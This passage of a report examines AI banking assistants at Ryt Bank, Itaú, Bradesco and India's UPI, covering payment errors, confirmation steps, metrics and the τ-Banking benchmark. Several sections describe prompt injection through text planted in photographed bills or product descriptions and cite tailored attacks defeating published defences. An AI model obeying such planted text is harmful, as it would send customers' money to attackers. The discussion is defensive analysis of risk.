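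Published defences have had the same problem. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tailored attacks to each of 12 defences against prompt injection and related attacks. The tailored attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the developers of most of them had reported success rates close to zero. A bank that tests its guardrail only against known attacks will therefore overestimate how well it works.

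None of these percentages applies directly to Ryt AI. The tests used different models, some of them now old, and the agents in AgentDojo could send money without anyone's approval. Ryt AI's payment agent can only fill in fields. If an attack succeeds, the result is a confirmation screen with the attacker's account on it, which the customer must still approve. The registered name may alert the customer to the attack.

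But a customer who has just photographed an RM80 water bill expects a payment of RM80 and may check only the amount. Keeping the payment below RM250 could also avoid the second authentication. For payments from images, the bank could show the recipient's registered name in large type next to the relevant part of the picture, so the customer can compare the two.

Chua and colleagues tested attempts by users to get round the model's rules or make it reveal its instructions, but they do not mention planted text in bills, and they give no success rates for any attack. They describe an image filter that blocks material such as nudity and violence, but it isn't clear whether the text that the software reads from an image also goes through the guardrail. PYMNTS mentions prompt injection and voice impersonation as general risks for conversational banking, also without figures.

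### Whether the rules require an in-house model

Chua and colleagues write that building their own model was "a regulatory requirement, not a design preference". They argue that a bank must be able to control a model's training data and updates and explain both to its regulator. A bank can't do this with an open model whose developer doesn't disclose the training data, even if the model runs on the bank's own computers.

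That is a reasonable argument for building a model, but the paper cites no rule requiring it. The central bank's technology-risk policy, as reproduced in Secure Controls Framework's catalogue of security requirements, allows banks to use outside cloud services, even for critical systems. They must first assess the risks, and they must keep control of customers' data and the encryption keys. This version took effect on 28 November 2025, after Ryt Bank's launch, so it does not show which rules applied when the bank was building ILMU.

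The central bank also published a discussion paper on AI in August 2025. The paper lists overreliance on third-party tools as a risk, according to MLex's *Malaysia's central bank releases AI discussion paper* (2025), but the law firm HHQ notes in *Bank Negara Malaysia's Discussion Paper* that the paper is not binding. Fintech News Malaysia, writing about the paper, says many institutions are "opting" to develop AI in-house, partly to meet regulatory expectations. The word "opting" implies that the law doesn't require them to.

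Ryt Bank's terms are the best evidence against a strict requirement. Under them, outside companies may provide some of Ryt AI's features "wholly or partially", and the bank can replace those companies when necessary. This is also hard to reconcile with the paper's description of Ryt AI as built entirely in-house. ILMU comes from a sister company, and PYMNTS reports that the system runs on Alibaba Cloud. Ant Digital Technologies (2026) says it deployed AI technology jointly with the bank, and Tencent Cloud has also announced a partnership, though neither company claims to supply the language model.

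Ryt Bank most likely uses an in-house model because this makes it easier to satisfy the central bank, not because the rules forbid the alternatives. However, a private condition of the bank's licence could require it.

The origin of the RM250 threshold is also unclear. Chua and colleagues call it a regulatory requirement. An older version of the technology-risk policy, quoted by the fraud-software company Clari5, required banks to set "appropriate limits" on each payment and on the running total if they skipped multi-factor authentication for low-risk payments. Banks also had to let customers lower those limits or choose the extra authentication. The RM250 figure may come from a more specific rule or from how Ryt Bank applied this one. The difference matters to a cautious customer, who might prefer to use a fingerprint for every payment.

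### Ryt Bank by late 2026

The 50,000 users in the paper are now a small fraction of the bank's customers. The bank had 1.2 million users by April 2026 and had processed more than 25 million transactions of all kinds (The Star, *Ryt Bank tops 1.2mil users in just over seven months*, 2026). In August it passed 1.5 million customers and became Malaysia's largest digital bank (Wong, *Ryt Bank is now Malaysia’s largest digital bank*, 2026). Its nearest rival in that report, GXBank, had passed 1.4 million in May.

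Nearly half of Ryt Bank's customers had adopted its assistant, Ryt AI, by April, according to The Exchange Asia's *Ryt Bank Hits 1.2 Million Users Just Seven Months After Launch*. Bernama's *Ryt Bank Marks First Anniversary With 1.5 Mln Customers* reports that customers used Ryt AI more than 10 million times in the bank's first year. If half of the 1.5 million customers used it, they did so about 13 times each, although many joined partway through the year.

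The bank does not say how many of the 10 million uses were payments. If half were, Ryt AI prepared an average of about 417,000 payments a month, and at an error rate of 0.5%, customers would be shown about 2,100 wrong payments a month. Promotions may have raised the number of uses. During its anniversary campaign, the bank paid rewards for referring a friend, and the friend could qualify by sending at least RM10 through Ryt AI.

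The assistant can also do more than the one in the paper. According to *Ryt AI*, an early Ryt Bank help page, it understood only English, but by August 2026 the service was also available in Malay and Chinese. It can now handle several requests in one conversation. If several of these are payments, each needs its own clear confirmation, because a mistake is easier to miss in a list of four transfers than on a screen showing one.

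The Ryt Groups feature lets friends split a restaurant bill by photographing the receipt. The assistant lists the items, adds tax and service charges, and works out what each person owes. If it reads RM18 as RM13, everyone's share may be slightly wrong, and the error could easily go unreported because few people will check the sums over a couple of ringgit.

The bank has also started letting people activate an account at a cash machine or bank branch. This opens it to Malaysians who have no online account elsewhere, but some of these customers will never have checked a payment on a phone before. In October 2026 the bank added Apple Pay, according to SoyaCincau's *Ryt Bank supports Apple Pay, here’s how to add it* (2026), which gives customers another way to pay without the assistant.

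Neither Wong nor Bernama mentions any wrong payments or successful attacks, but both were covering the bank's own anniversary announcement, where a bank would not report them. The announcement also did not update the 1.5% hallucination figure, although the assistant had gained new features and far more users since the researchers measured it.

Maybank, a much larger Malaysian bank, is moving more slowly. Ang (2026) reported in November, in *Maybank CTO not rushing to have customer facing AI agents*, that its chief technology officer, Giorgio Migliarina, wants AI agents to be auditable and predictable before customers use them. Maybank has an established business and reputation to protect, whereas Ryt Bank had to give people a reason to try a new bank. The same central bank regulates both, so regulation alone can't explain why Maybank is slower.

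## Itaú and Bradesco in Brazil: generative assistants for the whole customer base

Some large, established banks are less cautious than Maybank. In Brazil, Itaú Unibanco, the biggest bank in Latin America, launched a generative assistant called ia.i in July 2026 and aims to offer it to every customer by the end of the year. Its rival Bradesco has had an assistant, BIA, since 2016 and added generative AI for customers in 2024. Customers of both banks can pay by chat through Pix, the Brazilian central bank's instant-payment system.

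### What ia.i can do

Customers open ia.i from the home page of Itaú's app, then type or speak. According to Itaú Unibanco (2026), at launch it could help customers understand their finances, explain the bank's products, help with everyday money management and handle Pix payments. If a task is quicker to do by tapping, ia.i sends the customer to the right screen. It can also connect them with staff.

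The assistant needs only level 1 authority to explain a product and level 2 to look up a balance, but it needs at least level 3 to make a Pix payment. The bank's launch release does not describe how customers confirm a payment. The assistant might show its own summary for approval, or fill in the details and open the app's usual Pix screen. Carlos Eduardo Mazzei, the bank's technology director, said that ia.i supports customers without taking over their decisions, which suggests level 3 rather than level 4.

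That confirmation is especially important for voice payments. The Portuguese words *sessenta* (60) and *setenta* (70) are easy to confuse, like "sixty" and "sixteen" in NatWest's speech test.

The assistant also gives guidance based on a customer's finances, goals and stage of life. Bad advice can cost more than a wrong payment, even though advice changes nothing in the account and so would seem to need only level 2. Suppose a customer asks whether they can afford a loan with repayments of 900 Brazilian reais a month, and the assistant overlooks their rent and says yes. A confirmation screen won't catch this mistake, because it will correctly show the loan they asked for. Itaú plans to let customers compare and sign up for products through ia.i, so the same assistant could recommend a loan and then arrange it. The bank would earn interest on that loan, which is a good reason for someone to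 check the advice independently.

### How far the rollout has got

About 300,000 customers had ia.i in July. Itaú expected to reach about three million by September and everyone by the end of 2026. Writing in the newsletter *LatAm Tech Weekly*, juliadeluca describes a slightly narrower goal, which covers individual users of the bank's main app, and says the date depends on how the technology develops. juliadeluca works at Itaú but relies on public reporting, mostly from the Brazilian magazine Exame.

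It is unclear whether the bank reached three million. In mid-October, OpenAI's *How Itaú is building generative AI for its entire customer base* (2026) still gave about 300,000 for the first phase and described reaching the whole customer base as a goal. Two days later, Blake (2026), in *Itaú Extends Generative AI to All Customers by End of 2026*, repeated the September target without saying whether the bank had met it. By early December, ia.i had reached hundreds of thousands of people, but the evidence does not show that it had reached most customers. Itaú Unibanco (2026) announced that its film about ia.i would premiere during Jornal Nacional, Brazil's main evening news programme, when most of the bank's customers could not yet use the assistant.

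OpenAI supplies models to Itaú, so its account is partly an advertisement. None of the four figures at the top of the page measures how often ia.i is right. Two concern the size of the rollout, and the other two concern a tool for the bank's legal department.

Starting with 300,000 customers is still a sensible precaution, because it lets the bank find common mistakes before they affect everyone. It is much less useful for finding rare ones. Suppose each customer sends one Pix a month through ia.i, and one payment in 100,000 goes to the wrong person. The first 300,000 customers would have about three wrong payments a month, which the bank might well treat as unrelated complaints. At the same error rate, 30 million customers would have about 300. The first customers may also be easier to serve than the rest, for example if the bank chose people who already used the app heavily.

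### Pix by message

Itaú's customers could make payments by chat well before ia.i. Itaú Unibanco announced Pix on WhatsApp, by voice or text, in *Inteligência Itaú (Itaú Intelligence)*, published in November 2024. Ricardo Guerra, the bank's head of technology, told Exame that its internal systems could handle some of these requests without an outside LLM, which saves the cost of calling one. This seems reasonable, since a simple payment request contains little more than a recipient and an amount.

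Bradesco has a similar service. Its customers could already pay through WhatsApp in under ten seconds when the bank developed a generative version that also accepts speech and images, according to *A Big Bet on Generative AI Puts Bradesco Ahead of the Curve* by Bain, a consulting firm that advised Bradesco on its generative AI. In November 2025, Microsoft's *Banco Bradesco streamlines customer service with Azure AI Foundry, apps, and databases* described the new version as a pilot that would let customers make a Pix payment by voice in two steps. But Bradesco's *Relatório de Análise Econômica e Financeira*, its financial report for the fourth quarter of 2025, lists the service as available to all customers, by audio or text. Either the bank expanded it very quickly or Microsoft's description was already out of date.

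If the two steps are making the request and approving it, the customer has one chance to catch a mistake. Accepting images adds the risk that someone has hidden instructions for the assistant in them, as with the bills that Ryt Bank's customers photograph.

Customers could make payments by chat before LLMs existed. Aberje's *Bradesco and IBM transform the service of millions of users with BIA* describes an earlier version of BIA, built on IBM's Watson software, that could make transfers and pay bills. Generative AI lets customers phrase requests more freely, which is convenient when sending a voice message, but there are also more ways for the software to misinterpret them.

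The central bank has extended the deadline for disputing a Pix payment from 30 to 80 days, juliadeluca reports. The change is part of a campaign against fraud, so it may not help a customer who approved a payment that the assistant had filled in wrongly.

### What IARA removes, and what it can't check

Itaú built its own platform, IARA, which sits between its applications and the outside models. IARA controls which applications can use which models, tracks costs and applies the bank's rules on responsible AI. According to Blake, it also removes sensitive data before a message reaches a model from OpenAI or Anthropic.

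Suppose a customer writes, "Send R$50 to Ana Souza and R$80 to Bruno Lima." A common way to protect the names is to replace them with labels, so the outside model receives "Send R$50 to PERSON_1 and R$80 to PERSON_2". The model identifies the two payments and returns their details with the same labels. The bank's software then puts the names back. Blake does not explain whether IARA works this way or deletes the data.

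This protects privacy but does not ensure that the answer is right. If the model swaps the labels, the bank's software will put the wrong names back, and Ana will get R$80. If a customer asks about overdraft fees and the model invents a fee-free period, a privacy filter will not catch the error because the reply contains no personal data. Blake describes IARA as the bank's way of addressing hallucination as well as privacy, but preventing false replies would require a guardrail on the replies themselves. IARA may include one, but neither Blake nor juliadeluca describes it.

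The filter can also miss sensitive details or remove too much. A Brazilian customer number is easy to recognise because it has a fixed format, but "the clinic where my son gets his chemotherapy" is just as sensitive and has no fixed format. If the filter mistakes "Santos" for a surname and removes it, the model may not identify the question as one about a hotel bill in the city of Santos.

Besides filtering data, IARA chooses a model for each request, either from an outside supplier or from those the bank developed with NeoSpace, a Brazilian AI company. Itaú reportedly has more than 80 ready-made models available. It says its generative AI costs have fallen by 65% since 2022, partly because it uses expensive models only where they are needed. But two customers who ask the same question may get answers from different models, so the bank has to test each model as well as how IARA chooses between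 them.

The platform also has a long-term memory, so customers don't have to repeat everything in each conversation. It is useful for the assistant to remember that "Mum" means Maria Souza, but if it stores a different Maria by mistake, it could repeat the error every month.

Itaú combines outside models with its own, whereas Ryt Bank uses a model from its own group. Guerra still distinguishes between what the bank buys and what it builds, telling NeoFeed, a Brazilian business site, "If I outsource everything, I would be outsourcing Itaú's activity". Folha de S.Paulo's *Itaú anuncia compra da NeoSpace, startup de inteligência artificial* (2026) reports that the bank signed a contract in October 2026 to buy NeoSpace for R$2.9 billion. The purchase still needed approval from the competition authority and the central bank. Itaú said its work with NeoSpace had already brought results in lending,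 fraud prevention and managing customer relationships, so the price does not show how much the bank is spending on ia.i.

### Where Bradesco's 90% comes from

Bradesco's assistant has become a standard example of successful AI in banking. Bain writes in an explainer on generative AI that the bank's chatbot resolves customers' problems "without human intervention in 90% of cases". The explainer doesn't define the figure or give a source for it, but earlier versions of the figure show what it measures.

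| Source | Figure | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, October 2024 | 89% | Retention in BIA's first week of generative AI for digital customers |
| Bain, case study | 90% | Retention, explained as resolving needs without a person |
| Microsoft, November 2025 | 89% | Retention, explained as resolving inquiries without escalation |
| Bradesco, report for 2025 | 90% | *Retenção* (retention) |

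Retention here means containment. Bain and Microsoft, in explaining the 90% figure, presented it as a measure of problems solved. But the earliest of these accounts, Microsoft's *Bradesco achieves +80% resolution rate integrating Azure generative AI into BIA* (2024), reports retention and resolution separately, with 82% of requests resolved at the first level of service. By November 2025 Microsoft put the resolution rate at 83%.

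With a retention rate of 90% and a resolution rate of 83%, 900 of every 1,000 conversations would stay with BIA and 830 would count as resolved. If both rates cover the same conversations, in at least 70 of the 1,000 the customer got neither a solution nor a transfer to a person. The real number depends on how Bradesco defines a resolved request.

Bradesco's own report lists an 80% resolution rate alongside the 90% figure, but Microsoft gives 80% for the version of BIA that employees use, so the bank's 80% may not be about customers.

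Bradesco's *IA confiável*, a statement of its principles on AI, also reports that BIA understands 88% of customers' requests correctly and resolves them satisfactorily in the first interaction. This is closer to a measure of accuracy, although the bank does not explain how it tested this. It would mean that BIA misunderstands about one request in eight. The 88% probably doesn't cover the same conversations as the 90% that BIA handles without passing the customer to staff, because it appears alongside a total of 2.2 billion interactions since 2016, most of them with older versions of BIA.

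The generative version has had far less use. Bradesco counted 49 million interactions with it in 2025 and lists 25 million customers, or about two interactions per customer. That averages 134,000 interactions a day, which is hard to reconcile with Bain's statement that the chatbot serves millions of customers every day. Use may have grown a lot during the year. Bain may also have meant all of BIA's traffic, including the older technology.

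Bradesco's target for retention was 50%, according to Bain's case study. Beating it so easily could mean that the assistant is very good, that most customers ask simple questions, or that reaching a person is harder than the bank expected. To find out which, Bradesco could have staff read a random sample of retained conversations and phone the customers a week later to ask whether the problem was solved.

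### The missing figures

Neither Itaú's launch release nor Bradesco's summary of BIA's results in 2025 reports how often the assistant fills in the wrong recipient or amount, which would be the most useful figure for a customer about to send money. They also don't report how often customers correct or reject a payment on the confirmation screen, how many wrong payments go through anyway, or how often customers have to contact the bank again about the same problem. Itaú's release doesn't give a retention or accuracy rate for ia.i either. The improvements it lists for the version that employees use, such as service up to twice as fast, are predictions rather than results.

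Blake also notes that Itaú has not explained how it handles disputed answers or corrects wrong payment instructions. The bank could publish that process before it has any error rates to report, and customers will need it as soon as the first payment goes to the wrong person.

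## India: payments by voice and chat

Like Brazil, India has a national instant-payment system that people can use by voice or chat. Itaú and Bradesco built their own assistants to work with Brazil's Pix, whereas much of the work in India has come from the National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), which runs the payment system. NPCI has launched spoken payments, a service for basic phones and an assistant for disputes, and has tested payments inside ChatGPT. By June 2026 the dispute assistant had over a million users, but spoken payments were not widely used and the ChatGPT test had not led to a wider launch.

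The Unified Payments Interface (UPI) moves money directly between accounts at different banks within seconds. A customer links a bank account to an app, which need not be the bank's own. To pay, the customer scans a shop's QR code or chooses a person, enters the amount and types a secret UPI PIN. In August 2026, UPI handled 24.51 billion payments worth ₹29.82 trillion (Seth, *When AI takes over the daily UPI payments*, 2026), an average of about ₹1,200 ($13) each. NPCI developed UPI under the guidance of the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, but private companies run the most popular apps. Two of these, PhonePe and Google Pay, handled over 80% of payments in September 2025, according to *Fair Distribution of Digital Payments* (2026), so a new way of paying will reach relatively few people unless they offer it.

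### Paying by voice

NPCI launched Hello! UPI in 2023. A customer opens a UPI app and says something like "Send 500 rupees to Rahul". The software picks out the name and amount, and the customer types their PIN to approve the payment. According to TaxGuru, an Indian tax and compliance site, the service began with Hindi and English, with other Indian languages to follow. NPCI told its members to add the feature to their apps by 31 March 2024, using either their own AI models or NPCI's.

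A second service, UPI 123PAY, is for basic phones without internet access. Customers can ring a number and pay during the call, again approving the payment with their PIN, entered on the keypad. In DigFin's *NPCI dials in next 500 million Indians with A.I*, Praveena Rai, then NPCI's chief operating officer, presented AI as a way to let these customers pay by speaking. NPCI's white paper *Conversational Payments on UPI* describes conversational payments as a further step towards including more people.

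Razorpay, an Indian payments company, lists a limit of ₹100,000 (about $1,050) for each Hello! UPI payment in an app. For voice payments by phone, it lists ₹5,000 per call and ₹25,000 a day. The ₹5,000 limit may be out of date, because the Reserve Bank announced in October 2024 that it was raising the 123PAY limit to ₹10,000.

NPCI's chief executive, Dilip Asbe, has acknowledged that voice payments have not taken off. He thinks voice models need to become more accurate first, according to The Next Web's *India’s payments chief says AI will drive UPI from 750 million to* (2026). Accuracy is probably part of the explanation, but availability may matter too. Hello! UPI first went live on NPCI's own app, BHIM, according to Analytics India Magazine's *NPCI is Exploring AI-Powered Futuristic Payment Frontiers* (2024), and BHIM has only about 1% of the market.

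Speaking also saves less effort than it might seem. A customer in a shop can scan a QR code faster than they can say the shop's name, and they have to type the PIN either way. People who can't easily read the screen stand to gain most from voice payments, but they are also the least able to use the screen to check that the software heard them correctly.

### When the software mishears

Suppose a customer wants to send Rahul ₹7,000 and says "Rahul ko saat hazaar rupaye bhejo". If the software mishears *saat* (seven) as *saath* (sixty), it prepares a payment of ₹60,000. In an app, that is under the ₹100,000 limit, so only the customer can stop it. On a phone call with a ₹10,000 limit, the ₹60,000 payment would fail.

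The usual measure of speech recognition, the word error rate, does not distinguish this mistake from a harmless one. The rate is the number of words that the software gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. The customer's sentence has six words, so hearing *saath* instead of *saat* gives an error rate of 17%. Hearing a slightly different form of *bhejo* ("send") gives the same rate, but the payment would still be correct.

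Even a low average error rate can affect many payments. If the software gets each word wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others, it has a 14% chance of getting at least one of the three words for Rahul's name and the amount wrong. The true figure could be higher, because names and numbers are often the hardest words to recognise, as they were in NatWest's speech test. The error rates from that test can't be applied to Indian customers, who speak different languages and use different software, and Asbe gave no error rate for Hello! UPI.

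Many Indians also mix Hindi and English in the same sentence, a style known as Hinglish, so speech software can't assume that a sentence is in one language. The word *do* is an English verb, the Hindi for "two" and part of the Hindi phrase *bhej do* ("send"). In "Rahul ko do sau bhej do" ("send Rahul two hundred"), the first *do* is part of the amount and the second is part of the verb. Regional accents and street noise make speech recognition harder still.

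Customers can catch a misheard name more easily if the app shows the account holder's registered name, as Ryt Bank's does. On a basic phone, they may have to check by ear, and "Rahul" and "Rahil" sound similar on a bad line. The service could reduce mistakes in the amount by reading it back one digit at a time, since "seven, zero, zero, zero" is hard to confuse with "six, zero, zero, zero, zero".

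### Why customers type the PIN

Anyone standing nearby could overhear a spoken PIN, and anyone with a recording could reuse it. Typing the PIN keeps it out of any recording, and someone who can imitate the customer's voice still can't approve a payment without it.

Typing the PIN also gives the customer a moment to look at the amount, but this protection is weaker, because a customer who types it automatically after every request will approve ₹60,000 as readily as ₹7,000.

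Identifying customers by voice would remove the need to type. Banks in several countries have identified callers by comparing their voices with earlier recordings, and NPCI's white paper lists voice recognition among the ways AI could verify a payment. But if someone copies a customer's voice, the customer can't change it as they could a PIN.

Reporters have shown that such checks can fail. In 2017, the twin brother of BBC reporter Dan Simmons got into Simmons's HSBC account by imitating his voice, without any AI. In 2023, Motherboard journalist Joseph Cox got into his own Lloyds Bank account over the phone with an AI-generated copy of his voice. He also had to give his date of birth, which most people don't keep secret. Both were tests with the account holder's agreement, so they show that the attack is possible but not how often criminals succeed with it.

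Aaron Bugal of the security company Sophos warns in Computer Weekly's *Why voice is becoming India’s next payment frontier* that a few seconds of audio are now enough to impersonate someone. The article describes no thefts of this kind, and most of the people it quotes work for companies that sell payment or security technology. It puts customers' losses from all kinds of UPI fraud at nearly ₹10.9 billion ($113 million) across 1.34 million incidents in the 2023–24 financial year, which works out to about ₹8,100 per incident.

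Computer Weekly puts these losses at 0.5% of the value of all UPI payments, which looks about a hundred times too high. *Fair Distribution of Digital Payments* gives the value of UPI payments in 2023 as $2.19 trillion, and $113 million is about 0.005% of that. The periods don't match exactly, but that can't explain so large a gap.

A voice check can still be useful alongside other evidence. Suppose a bank receives a million calls, 100 of them from criminals using cloned voices, and its check catches 90% of the clones but also rejects 2% of genuine customers, for example because they have a cold or are calling from a noisy street. If the bank relied on the check alone, it would stop 90 criminals and let in 10, and it would lock out about 20,000 customers, more than 200 for each criminal stopped.

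The bank would do better to ask customers who fail the voice check for more proof and to require another check from those who pass. Ramkumar Subburaj of the payments company Phi Commerce recommends combining voice recognition with a PIN, a check that the customer is using their own phone, and monitoring for unusual payments. These checks work best if a criminal can't defeat several of them at once. Someone who steals an unlocked phone, for instance, may get both the registered device and recordings of its owner's voice.

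None of this protects customers who are themselves deceived by a cloned voice. If someone who sounds like their daughter calls asking for ₹8,000, they will send it from their own phone with the correct PIN. In research by the security company McAfee, 70% of people were not confident that they could tell a cloned voice from a real one.

### An assistant for payments that go wrong

Customers have made more use of UPI Help, NPCI's assistant for problems with payments. It explains why a payment failed, tracks complaints and manages mandates, which are standing permissions for a company to take regular payments. According to Outlook Money, NPCI first piloted it with a limited group, with access through banks and NPCI's own help service and later through UPI apps. NPCI's *FiMI* (2026), a paper on the language model behind it, lists the assistant's languages as English, Hindi and Hinglish. Asbe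 said in June that UPI Help served more than a million users.

Looking up a payment needs only level 2 authority. Pausing or cancelling a mandate changes the account, so it needs at least level 3. The assistant can't send money to anyone new, so the worst it can do is leave a payment running that the customer wanted to stop, or stop one they wanted to keep.

NPCI's engineers first used a general-purpose LLM with detailed written instructions, as NatWest did for its fraud agent. *FiMI* reports that the model handled the vocabulary of Indian payments poorly and gave different replies to the same request. The engineers also had to rewrite the instructions for each new feature. They then trained their own version of Mistral Small 24B, an open model from the French company Mistral, on financial text and about 108,000 artificial conversations.

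NPCI's version of Mistral's model was tested on 1,076 conversations written by hand, some with deliberate typing errors or angry customers. The table compares it with Mistral's standard model on whether each made the right tool calls.

| Task | Standard model, English | NPCI's model, English | Standard model, Hindi | NPCI's model, Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a payment | 88.9 | 93.5 | 85.6 | 92.6 |
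| List all mandates | 83.8 | 94.7 | 67.9 | 93.4 |
| Get one mandate's details | 33.6 | 76.2 | 7.2 | 75.5 |
| Pause a mandate | 15.4 | 42.0 | 4.1 | 40.5 |
| Restart a mandate | 35.3 | 68.2 | 0.0 | 51.4 |
| Cancel a mandate | 33.3 | 77.4 | 14.6 | 76.7 |

The scores are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and fall when the model misses a call it should make or makes one it shouldn't. If 100 customers want to pause a mandate and the model makes 90 calls to do so, 40 of them correct, it has missed 60 customers and made 50 wrong calls. Its score is 42, the same as that of NPCI's model in English.

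Training clearly helped, especially in Hindi. But the model is still much weaker at pausing and restarting mandates than at looking up payments, and mistakes in those tasks can cost customers money. A customer who asks the assistant to pause a gym membership the day before a payment is due may be charged anyway. If the assistant cancels a mandate instead of pausing it, the customer has to set up a new one, because cancelling can't be undone. The model scored 42 for pausing, so the bank or app should show the mandate's new status on the screen rather than rely on the chat to report it correctly.

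*FiMI* also gives separate scores only for English and Hindi, although most customers write in Hinglish, a mix of the two. NPCI looked at social media complaints about payment problems and found that 62.3% used Hinglish, while only 17.2% used ordinary English. The test conversations may include some Hinglish, but without a separate score it is unclear how well the model handles it.

### The banks' own assistants

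Large Indian banks have had chatbots for years. HDFC Bank launched one called EVA in 2017, when such assistants mostly answered questions about products and branches. The bank is now working with NPCI on FiMI Banking, a more capable model for retail banking. Retail Banker International reports that NPCI introduced the model in September 2026 and built it on Gemma, Google's family of open models. It is meant for agents that carry out tasks in a bank's systems as well as answer questions.

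NPCI published two tests with the model, so other banks and researchers can check the model's results and test their own agents. One has 799 scripted conversations covering six areas of retail banking, and it scores an agent's safety, actions and replies. The other has 1,000 tasks in which a second model plays the customer, so the conversation can go differently each time. This is closer to real use if the simulated customer is realistic. Both tests use invented accounts, and Retail Banker International reports no scores for either.

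This approach is more open than Bank of America's or Itaú's. If HDFC Bank offers the model to customers, it could publish the same scores for the finished assistant, along with the number of wrong actions in live use.

### Reserving money for an assistant to spend

NPCI, Razorpay and OpenAI announced a pilot of payments inside ChatGPT on 9 October 2025. BigBasket, an online grocer owned by the Tata group, was one of the first shops to take part. In an example from Razorpay (2025), a customer asks ChatGPT to order the ingredients for a Thai vegetable curry for four. ChatGPT searches BigBasket's catalogue, suggests products and places the order after a single confirmation. The announcement does not list supported languages, and the example is in English.

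Customers don't need to type their PIN for every order because they can set money aside first. The feature that allows this, UPI Reserve Pay, lets someone reserve a sum for one merchant and make several payments from it, according to NPCI's *Brand Guideline*. The money can come from a bank account, a credit card or an agreed credit line. Razorpay's *UPI Reserve Pay* explains the process for businesses. For a customer who reserves ₹2,000 for groceries, it works like this:

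1. **The customer reserves the money.** They choose the amount and type their UPI PIN. The ₹2,000 stays in their account, but they can't spend it elsewhere.
2. **The assistant places an order.** The customer asks for vegetables, and the assistant chooses products that come to ₹640.
3. **The shop takes the payment.** It collects exactly ₹640 from the reserve, without another PIN.
4. **The reserve gets smaller.** The assistant can now spend up to ₹1,360 at the same shop.
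5. **The reserve ends** when the money runs out or after 90 days at most. The bank then releases anything left.

Setting up the reserve is a level 3 action because nothing happens until the customer approves it. Later orders could be at level 3 or level 4. In the BigBasket example, the customer still confirms the order, so it is at level 3 even though they don't type a PIN. But Reserve Pay itself doesn't require that confirmation. If the company that runs the assistant removed it, the assistant would be spending at level 4, and the payment system would process the order in the same way.

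A customer can reserve up to ₹10,000 (about $105) with each merchant. This limits the loss at any one merchant, but someone with full reserves at three could lose ₹30,000. The ₹10,000 maximum is a tenth of the limit for an ordinary voice payment in an app, but about eight times the average UPI payment. Even if the assistant never makes a mistake, a customer with ₹12,000 in the bank who reserves ₹10,000 has only ₹2,000 left for everything else.

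The limit does not ensure that an order is right. If a customer asks for 2 kg of onions and the assistant orders 20 kg at ₹40 a kilo, the shop can still take the ₹800. The payment system receives the merchant and the amount but not the items ordered, so the customer needs to see the order before it goes through to catch the mistake.

Tying the reserved money to one merchant gives some protection against prompt injection. Text planted in a product description might make the assistant buy the wrong thing, but it couldn't make the assistant send the money to a stranger's bank account. The protection is weaker on an online marketplace, where the attacker might be one of the sellers.

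Customers may find it harder to stop the assistant than to start it. Razorpay promised "instant revocation" in the ChatGPT pilot, but *UPI Reserve Pay (SBMD) FAQs*, from the Indian payments company Pine Labs, explains that customers can't cancel a reserve in their UPI app and have to ask the merchant. The pilot may pass the customer's request to the merchant automatically, in which case they could both be right. Otherwise, a customer who notices the assistant ordering the wrong things has to rely on the merchant selling them to cancel the reserve. A cancel button in the UPI app would solve this.

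Few people can use the feature so far. Razorpay lists four apps that support it (BHIM, INDmoney, Navi and Paytm), but not PhonePe or Google Pay. Pine Labs lists merchant types that include grocers, pharmacies, fast-food restaurants and taxis. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that no wider rollout had followed the demonstration with Razorpay.

### Paying without asking each time

In June 2026 the Indian company Pine Labs launched P3P, a system that lets an AI agent choose products, negotiate and pay after the customer has given permission once. The first platform to use it is Gullak, where customers can have an agent buy gold when it reaches a price they choose, according to ANI's *Pine Labs Launches AI Agentic Payment Protocol for Frictionless UPI Transactions* (2026). This is level 4 authority, but it is a cautious first use, because buying at a set price leaves the agent little to decide,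 whereas restocking a kitchen requires far more judgement.

NPCI planned a national system that would let AI agents make small payments without approval for each one, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India Preparing Framework to Let AI Agents Make Small UPI Payments Without* (2026), a Reuters report. Apetrei (2026), in *India prepares agentic payments rollout on UPI network*, adds that the system would build on Reserve Pay and on UPI Circle, which lets an account holder authorise another person or an AI agent to pay on their behalf. The ₹10,000 limit and the 90-day period could both change for agents. If NPCI raised the limit to ₹50,000, for example, customers could lose five times as much before they had to enter a PIN again.

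The launch was due on 10 September 2026 at a conference in Mumbai, but NPCI put it on hold the day before. According to Business Standard's *UPI's AI protocol temporarily on hold as NPCI builds safeguards* (2026), NPCI still needed clearance from the Reserve Bank and expected to spend the next few months on the outstanding concerns, including how to protect users and who is liable when an agent goes wrong. The system would register agents, check that each one is genuine and record what its user has allowed it to do.

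Those checks would stop an unauthorised agent, but they may not stop an authorised one from misunderstanding its instructions. Seth gives the example of a customer who tells an agent to keep weekly grocery spending below ₹2,000. If the customer has reserved ₹2,000 at each of two shops, the agent could spend ₹1,500 at each and exceed the budget by ₹1,000 without exceeding either reserve. Neither shop would know about the other order, so the customer would depend on the agent to track the total. Asbe wants systems to record each user's instructions and consent, which would at least let the customer prove afterwards that they had set a weekly limit.

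## A test of whether AI agents can resolve bank customers' requests

Banks rarely publish how often their assistants get a request wrong. τ-Banking (τ is the Greek letter tau) is a public test that measures this for AI agents at a fictional bank. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) introduced the test in March 2026, when the best agent completed about a quarter of the tasks on a single attempt. By the start of December, the best score was just over half.

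### How the test works

The invented bank, Rho-Bank, has 698 documents on topics from savings accounts to buy-now-pay-later plans. Some describe products, and others are staff instructions for replacing a card or closing an account. Each of the 97 tasks is a typed conversation with a customer, played by a second LLM whose instructions are hidden from the agent. For example, the customer might be instructed to wait until the agent has frozen all three of their cards before mentioning that one has turned up in a jacket pocket.

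The agent starts with 14 tools. Another 51 appear only in the documents, under names that include a number the agent can't guess, such as "freeze_debit_card_3892". It has to find the right document before it can unlock and use one of these tools. The average task requires 18.6 documents and 9.5 tool calls, and the longest requires 33 calls.

At the end, a program compares the bank's database with what it should contain. There is no partial credit, so an agent that orders the right card but sends it to an old address fails.

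Two reviewers who had not written the tasks checked that each one was solvable. The simulated customers seem fairly dependable too, since annotators read 194 conversations and found only four in which the customer made a mistake serious enough to spoil the task.

### The lost wallet

In one example, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a bank card. Given the account's recent transactions, Rho-Bank's rules for that card require the agent to cancel the card instead, although freezing seems sensible because the customer can reverse it if the wallet turns up.

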